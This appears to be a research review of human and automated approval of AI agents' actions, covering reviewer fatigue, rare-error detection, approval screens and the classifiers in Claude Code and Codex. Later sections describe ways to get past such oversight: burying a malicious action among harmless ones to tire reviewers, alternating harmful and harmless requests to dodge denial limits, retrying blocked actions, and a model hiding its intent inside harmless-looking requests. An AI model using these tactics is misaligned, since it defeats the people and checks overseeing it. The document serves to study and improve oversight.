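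The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so Angelova and colleagues could compare strict and lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient. On average, the judges' decisions led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests that was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. If the researchers had instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

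The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had committed a serious violent crime.

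Following the algorithm more often doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, which were randomly assigned to either show the judge the algorithm's recommendation or withhold it. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5% but did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, though only as a range, because it would have released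 some people whom the judge did not. Even so, the algorithm would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, would also have imposed more.

The two studies' different standards may explain part of their disagreement. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and measured only how well judges chose whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted unnecessary bail as an error, and the Dane County algorithm was harsher than the judge. The judge may therefore have done better by being more lenient, without being any better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the same risk tool, imposing cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of cases when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 46.1% when they had.

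### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different locations. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired.

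The main outcome was how long hires stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays that were 6–7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

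Some managers might make exceptions because their best-rated applicants happen to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The researchers also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, although they had output data for only about a quarter of hires.

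Managers were not randomly given more or less freedom, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The data also didn't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 laboratory experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

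The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

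Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

Most of those experiments used older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger analysis of experiments with generative AI, found a loss again. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes contributed to the comparison with the better of the two, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Results varied widely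 between experiments, and tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

Some studies are exceptions to the average. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), although GPT-4o is much weaker than current models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the people and the models made different mistakes. That study pooled everyone's diagnoses, whereas an approval gate gives one person a veto.

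People may also do better if they find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. When the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations with feedback tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30), while those without feedback tended to do worse (g = −0.31). The first estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero, and no study had randomly assigned feedback. If feedback does matter, selective labels are a problem for reviewers as well as researchers. People who reject an agent's action rarely find out what the action would have done, so they have little chance to learn from unnecessary rejections.

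### Dismissed warnings in medicine

In hospitals, an "override" usually means that a doctor prescribes a drug despite a software warning. This is the reverse of rejecting an agent's action. The closest equivalent for an agent is when a user allows an action that an automated reviewer has blocked.

Doctors dismiss most warnings, and the share of dismissals that are appropriate varies greatly. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction warnings at primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, of which doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers examined 496 dismissals by the doctors who dismissed warnings most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

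Dismissals were appropriate much less often for warnings about drugs and kidney function. Doctors dismissed 78.2% of 4,120 such warnings in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 dismissals appropriate. But doctors are right to ignore some warning systems, because most of the warnings are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* looked at 382 warnings about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often dismissed, and found only 7.3% clinically relevant.

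These reviews used medical records to judge decisions, so they don't show how many patients were harmed because a warning was dismissed, or how many would have been helped if a warning had been followed.

Doctors can also depart from written guidelines, and Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether these departures are justified. Abaluck and co-authors found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

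### What carries over to agents' actions

The studies of judges and managers apply best to actions that are dangerous for any user, such as sending passwords to a stranger. A judge's private information is useful only if it predicts what the defendant will do, and most judges used theirs badly. Users may likewise reject commands for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as an unfamiliar name.

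These studies apply less well when an action is bad because the user doesn't want it. The law defines which outcomes judges should prevent, and a new arrest counts as one whatever the judge thinks. At an approval gate, the user's wishes partly determine which outcomes are bad. Users can still forget a restriction or misread a prompt, but they know what they want much better than a judge knows what a stranger will do.

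The experiments with people and AI are most relevant when a user can overrule an automated reviewer. Anthropic's classifier was much better than its testers at catching planted dangerous commands, and letting people make the final decision tended to make results worse where the AI was stronger. But if either the person or the classifier can block an action, the person can't let through anything the classifier has blocked. Adding a person can then only increase the number of dangerous actions caught, though it also adds false rejections and delay.

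The differences between judges probably carry over too, since people who approve agents' actions also vary in skill and attention. A company would have difficulty identifying its best 10% of reviewers. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but could not reliably identify them even with an average of about 600 cases per judge.

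## What makes approvals more or less informative?

Even if a company can't identify its best reviewers, it has some control over how many requests they see, how rare the bad ones are, what the screen shows and when the agent stops to ask. Researchers have studied each of these conditions, though often with security warnings or X-ray images rather than agents' requests.

### Habituation

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a common explanation. The brain keeps a mental model of a warning after first seeing it and compares later warnings with that model. If they look similar, the person unconsciously pays less attention to them. Approval prompts are likely to cause habituation because a request to delete a database usually appears in the same box, with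 the same buttons, as a request to list the files in a folder.

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and only partly recovered overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less often.

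The same paper reviews earlier, shorter studies. In one online study, Bravo-Lillo and co-authors got people used to a dialog box and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. Anthropic's planted test had a similar design, and its testers also caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Vance and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for showing far more warnings in a session than people normally see. This criticism matters less for agents, since a single session can easily produce dozens of prompts.

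*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication that apparently could not reproduce the original data from one study of habituation to warnings. But the replication added a payment, which may have changed how people behaved.

If habituation leads a reviewer to approve some requests unread, the reviewer's approvals become less informative. The hypothetical reviewer introduced at the start catches 60% of bad actions and rejects about 2% of good ones. If this reviewer approves every other request without reading it, both rates halve. A rejection is still as strong a warning, because the ratio between the rates is the same, but an approval now lowers the odds that an action is bad by 29% instead of 59%. At a base rate of 1%, the average verdict provides about 0.011 bits of information instead of 0.023.

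One way to slow habituation is to keep changing how a warning looks. When Vance and colleagues added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom, attention and adherence fell more slowly. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that the advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% gain.

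These experiments tested warnings, not agents' requests. Adherence is only part of what matters at an approval gate, because a prompt that alarms people may also lead them to reject more good actions. A jiggling prompt may get someone to look at `python3 setup.py`, but it doesn't show what the script does.

### A model in which more review is less safe

If attention runs out, asking for more approvals could let more bad actions through. Turan simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. After ℓ requests, the simulated reviewer catches a bad action with probability

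r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

An AI model gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score. A gate sends actions at or above a threshold to the reviewer and lets the rest run. A bad action can get through because its score was too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest bad actions through.

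| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Bad actions that get through at that share | Bad actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. Turan acknowledges that the finding that full review is less safe follows directly from that assumption. The percentages don't show how much a real gate should send for review.

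The result also depends on the risk scores, because sending the reviewer fewer requests helps only if the gate mostly removes good ones. If bad actions were spread evenly through the queue and the gate skipped 36% of requests at random, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 41% of the bad actions, down from about 48% with full review. The share falls because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five.

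The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. It also never takes a break, while people's attention partly recovers overnight. About two thirds of the 125 actions count as bad, including many that Turan labelled only as needing approval. A sensible reviewer might allow some of those.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer out. When the gate sent 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time at either review rate. A company could limit such attacks by pausing any agent that makes an unusual number of requests, instead of relying on the reviewer to stay alert.

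### When bad actions are rare

Even a rested reviewer may miss a larger share of bad actions when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there.

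*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed when targets became rare (Hedges' g = 0.13, not statistically significant), but they became much less willing to report a target on the same evidence (g = −1.80). The true drop in willingness may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

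This kind of change affects approvals differently from inattention. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of bad actions and rejects 16% of good ones. If the reviewer starts to require more evidence before rejecting anything, without getting worse at telling good from bad, those rates might become 50% and 2.3%. (This assumes the standard signal-detection model, in which the evidence for good and bad actions follows two overlapping bell curves.) At a base rate of 1%, the average verdict carries about 0.016 bits before the change and 0.017 after it. The average barely changes because rejections become stronger evidence while approvals become weaker. But the share of bad actions that get through rises from 16% to 50%, which could be disastrous if bad actions do a lot of harm.

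A team could use planted tests to tell the two problems apart. The catch rate and the false-rejection rate should fall by about the same proportion if reviewers are approving requests unread, but the false-rejection rate should fall faster if they are demanding more evidence before they object. The right response would also differ, since a reviewer who reads carefully but rarely objects may just need to know that the company would accept more false alarms.

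Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of agents' actions rarely get explicit feedback, so the effect on them may be smaller than in those experiments. But they see many approved commands cause no trouble, which could also teach them that problems are rare.

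### Do planted tests counter the effect?

People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to do so by Wolfe and co-authors, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one attempt improved detection of rare targets. It inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Greying out an approval button for five seconds may therefore do little by itself to help people catch rare problems.

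Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets throughout the task, as a planted test would. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 that all contained a T, and told students after each of the 50 where the T had been. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and made no more false alarms.

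In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at objects that resembled the target they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result. There was no clear sign that they searched more thoroughly overall.

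A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the feedback was necessary. Four fifths of the planted targets were one letter, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Planted targets helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common, but the less frequently planted letter showed a clear gain only among students who received feedback.

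Planted tests can probably make reviewers better at catching the kinds of bad actions that the tests include. If a team plants only destructive commands, its reviewers may not get any better at noticing that an attachment contains data the user wanted to keep private. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues planted enough targets to raise the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. That much testing would be impractical at most approval gates.

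There is also some evidence against planted tests. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though this is a demanding comparison because double screening takes twice as much of people's time. Rewards may be another option. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets carried larger rewards than others, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

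In all of these experiments, people looked for an object in a picture. A reviewer of an agent's action can usually see the whole request but has to work out what it means, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### What the screen shows

The three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested how well people could work out what an agent had done. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code, and shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

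In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct total. Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, and many focused on the final answer.

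The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display was a paragraph explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example, that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
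|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took longest. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

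For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with the original one. Average accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one.

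When participants caught an error, it took them about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6). It was also higher than when they caught an error with the new display (4.2). The study was too small to measure these differences precisely, and the new display may not have saved any time.

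The researchers suggest that green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the display by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a check mark. A real product that summarises an agent's work this way could have the same problem.

Richer approval screens helped more in Hossain and colleagues' study than in Magentic-UI's, perhaps because Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt left out facts that reviewers needed. Magentic-UI's original display already contained a full record, and participants could also search the web. Adding missing facts seems to help more than rearranging facts that people already have. A study with the same reviewers and tasks could test this.

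### When the agent asks

An agent can stop for approval after every step, at the end, or at points in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the approval schedule that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents that ran to the end of a task. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything after that.

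If each step has a probability p of being correct, the chance that the first mistake is at step m is

pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)

The model combines these chances with the time it takes to check, diagnose and redo work. Checking more often interrupts the user more but leaves less work to search and redo after an error. The schedule therefore places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable. In one five-step example, the first two steps each have a 70% chance of being correct and the rest each have an 85–90% chance. Once the user has verified step one, the schedule places checks after steps two, three and five.

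Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at intermediate points reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

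The study measured time, so it doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes this way. In the model, a user who checks a wrong result always recognises it, but participants in the eight-person study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Nearly every task in the larger experiment also contained a mistake. The agent in that experiment could redo any step, but if an agent has already emailed the wrong person, a check two steps later is too late to prevent it.

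Reviewing several steps together could reduce the number of requests and make bad ones less rare. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being bad, grouping steps in tens would give the reviewer a tenth as many requests, and 9.6% of them would contain at least one bad step. But each request would take longer to read, and the reviewer would have to find one bad step among nine good ones. Finding out whether grouping makes verdicts more informative would require planting bad steps in both single-step and grouped reviews and comparing the results.

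### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules before the agent starts. Yan's experiment compared this with two alternatives. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, with 11 required actions and 7 unrequested ones, which Yan calls "overreach". The first group decided on every action. In the second group, an AI model automatically allowed 8 of the required actions and referred every other action to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

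| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for the order of the actions and other differences, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among people recruited earlier, the rules group blocked 25 points less than those who decided on every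 action.

Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 did so under "allow" rules, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Approval rates could differ partly because people who chose "never" had no prompt to reject. But that can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by choosing "ask", or the rules made the assistant seem more trustworthy. We can't tell from Yan's experiment, because the three designs differed in several ways.

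"Never" would have worked well for private information, since none of the required actions involved reading it. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages, though they had to write their rule without knowing which requests would come up. Elsewhere, "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions but also 11 required ones.

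The group with automated review provides a small test of whether people block more overreach when they see fewer prompts and a larger share of them are bad. This group saw 10 prompts, 7 of them for overreach, while the first group saw the same 7 among 18 prompts. It blocked no more of the overreach than the first group did. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few for fatigue to matter, and bad actions were common in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about a full day's work. All three groups felt about equally in control, which suggests that user satisfaction isn't a reliable measure of how well a company's approval gate works.

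### Proposals that still need testing

Several other remedies are only suggestions so far. Yan proposes that an interface should show people which future actions an "ask" rule would require them to approve. It could also suggest narrower rules based on their past decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular colleague while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could replace the approval prompt with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Each would reduce the number of prompts, but users would have to approve any suggested rule, and they may do so as readily as they approve everything else.

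Zhou and colleagues suggest extending their model to include money, risk and emotional burden, and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* recommends testing "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept a machine's answer. For example, an approval screen could ask the user to name the recipient of a payment before showing the approval button.

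Turan proposes measuring how real reviewers' reliability changes as requests accumulate. A company could start by planting bad actions at random times during the working day and comparing how often reviewers catch them after 10, 50 and 100 requests. If it also planted good actions, it would learn whether tired reviewers approve everything or make more mistakes of both kinds, approving bad actions and rejecting good ones.

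## What should change in deployment when approvals carry little information?

A company that tests its reviewers by planting bad actions among its agents' requests may find that the reviewers catch only one in seven. It then has to make weaker claims about the approval step and decide whether to fix that step or rely on something else.

### What a safety claim can count

A risk assessment that relies on "human approval of every risky action" assumes a catch rate of 100% unless it gives another figure. The company should instead multiply the catch rate it measured for that kind of action by the share of bad actions that trigger an approval prompt. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 bad actions, of which 600 trigger a prompt and 400 run under standing rules. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of the prompted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop about 82 of the 1,000, while perfect reviewers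 would stop 600.

If software also reviews the actions, the company should measure people and software together, because they tend to miss the same ones.

Approvals that carry little information also make an agent more autonomous than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues grade financial agents from T0, which can only read or suggest, to T4, which acts without approval while software blocks anything outside fixed limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If people approve actions reflexively, an agent that a bank labels T2 is actually operating at T3, and the bank can find evidence of this in its own approval log.

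The grade matters because each grade relies on a different safeguard. At T3, a person has to take over when the agent asks, but people who watch a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. A T4 agent relies on software that can stop it, limit the damage and undo its changes. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent whose safeguards have passed their tests may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human backup. If nobody is really checking a bank's agent, the bank could therefore make it safer by acknowledging this and building suitable limits.

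*READY or Not* applies similar accounting to ordinary mistakes. In it, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define reliability as the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together complete successfully. When a company accepts some of the agent's results automatically and sends the rest to a person, that share has two parts:

R = (1 − e)a + eh

Here e is the share of cases sent to a reviewer, a is the success rate among cases accepted automatically, and h is the success rate among cases the reviewer resolves. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. The company sends 300 cases to a reviewer, including 120 of the 200 errors, and accepts the other 700, of which 620 are right. If the reviewer never spoils a right answer, the final success rate depends on how many of the 120 errors they correct.

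| Reviewer | Right answers among the 300 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error | 300 | 92.0% |
| Corrects 13.6% of errors | 196 | 81.6% |
| Approves everything | 180 | 80.0% |

Chatrath and colleagues choose which cases people should review by comparing policies on one set of cases, picking the one that meets a reliability target with the least human review, and testing it on cases they held back. They tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, where an agent answers a question about a patient's record. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Raising this to 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because the policy could pick out Sonnet 5's doubtful answers more easily.

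Those audits were finished before anyone reviewed them, so the researchers could replay saved results under different policies. At an approval gate, a rejection changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues note that a company then has to run or simulate each policy, which costs more.

### How automated reviewers decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to weak human review by letting a model answer most approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, tools that only read or search run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier.

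The classifier first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, such as no mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The classifier should not treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as permission.

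Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from what the classifier receives. The agent therefore can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow an action, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

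Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

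Auto-review's approval rate is about 99%, compared with 97% for Claude Code's human users. The rate alone shows little, as it does for people, but both companies also tested their reviewers on actions they knew were bad.

| Reviewer | Test | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
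| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |
| OpenAI, April | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The highest miss rate comes from the only set of real actions, which contained 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's lowest figure covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included others, such as destructive deletions, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

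Anthropic also reported how Apollo's tests improved its classifier. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

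Anthropic's full classifier blocked only 0.4% of good actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. But adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions it missed from 6.6% to 17% on the real set.

These rates would make an automated reviewer far more valuable than a typical human gate. In the earlier example, where a bad action does $10,000 of harm and 0.1% of actions are bad, the human gate gained $0.26 per action. A classifier that misses 17% of bad actions and blocks 0.4% of good ones would gain about $8.22 per action before its running costs. Only about 0.017% of the actions it allowed would be bad, below the 0.081% at which the human gate breaks even. If people also had to approve those actions, and they caught bad ones and rejected good ones at the same rates as before, this extra step would lose the company about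 $0.87 per action.

That calculation covers dangers that software can recognise. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

A good test result can also come from the agent's own resistance to attacks rather than from its reviewer. For Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks that tried to hijack an agent through text it read. None succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran with no checks, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing to stop. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

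### When a decision goes back to a person

A blocked agent can try again, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting one through before being blocked three times in a row. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance is probably lower, but this risk explains why both companies limit retries.

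Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any approved request resets the count of consecutive denials, so without the ten-denial limit an agent could avoid interruption by alternating harmful requests with harmless ones.

Codex users can also approve an action that auto-review denied. They select the action from a list, and the agent may retry that exact action once. Auto-review then takes the approval into account but can still deny the action if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

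By 2 December 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code, starting with version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Earlier versions start in auto mode only on individual and team plans. Users and administrators can choose another mode, and some actions still bring up a prompt in auto mode, including any that match a rule telling Claude Code to ask. As of May 2026, Codex users had to turn Auto-review on, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026).

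### Fewer prompts or better-supported people?

The vendors argue that frequent prompts make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues say this is because users turn off all restrictions, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. In one configuration file, they found a standing permission for Codex to launch another copy of itself without safeguards. Such users would be better off with an imperfect automated reviewer than with approval prompts they have disabled.

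Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same fatigue. They argue that overseeing automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People who rarely do a task themselves get worse at judging it, and beginners may never learn. Showing people fewer prompts doesn't solve this. In OpenAI's example, a person has to step in for three actions out of 10,000, probably without having followed the other 9,997.

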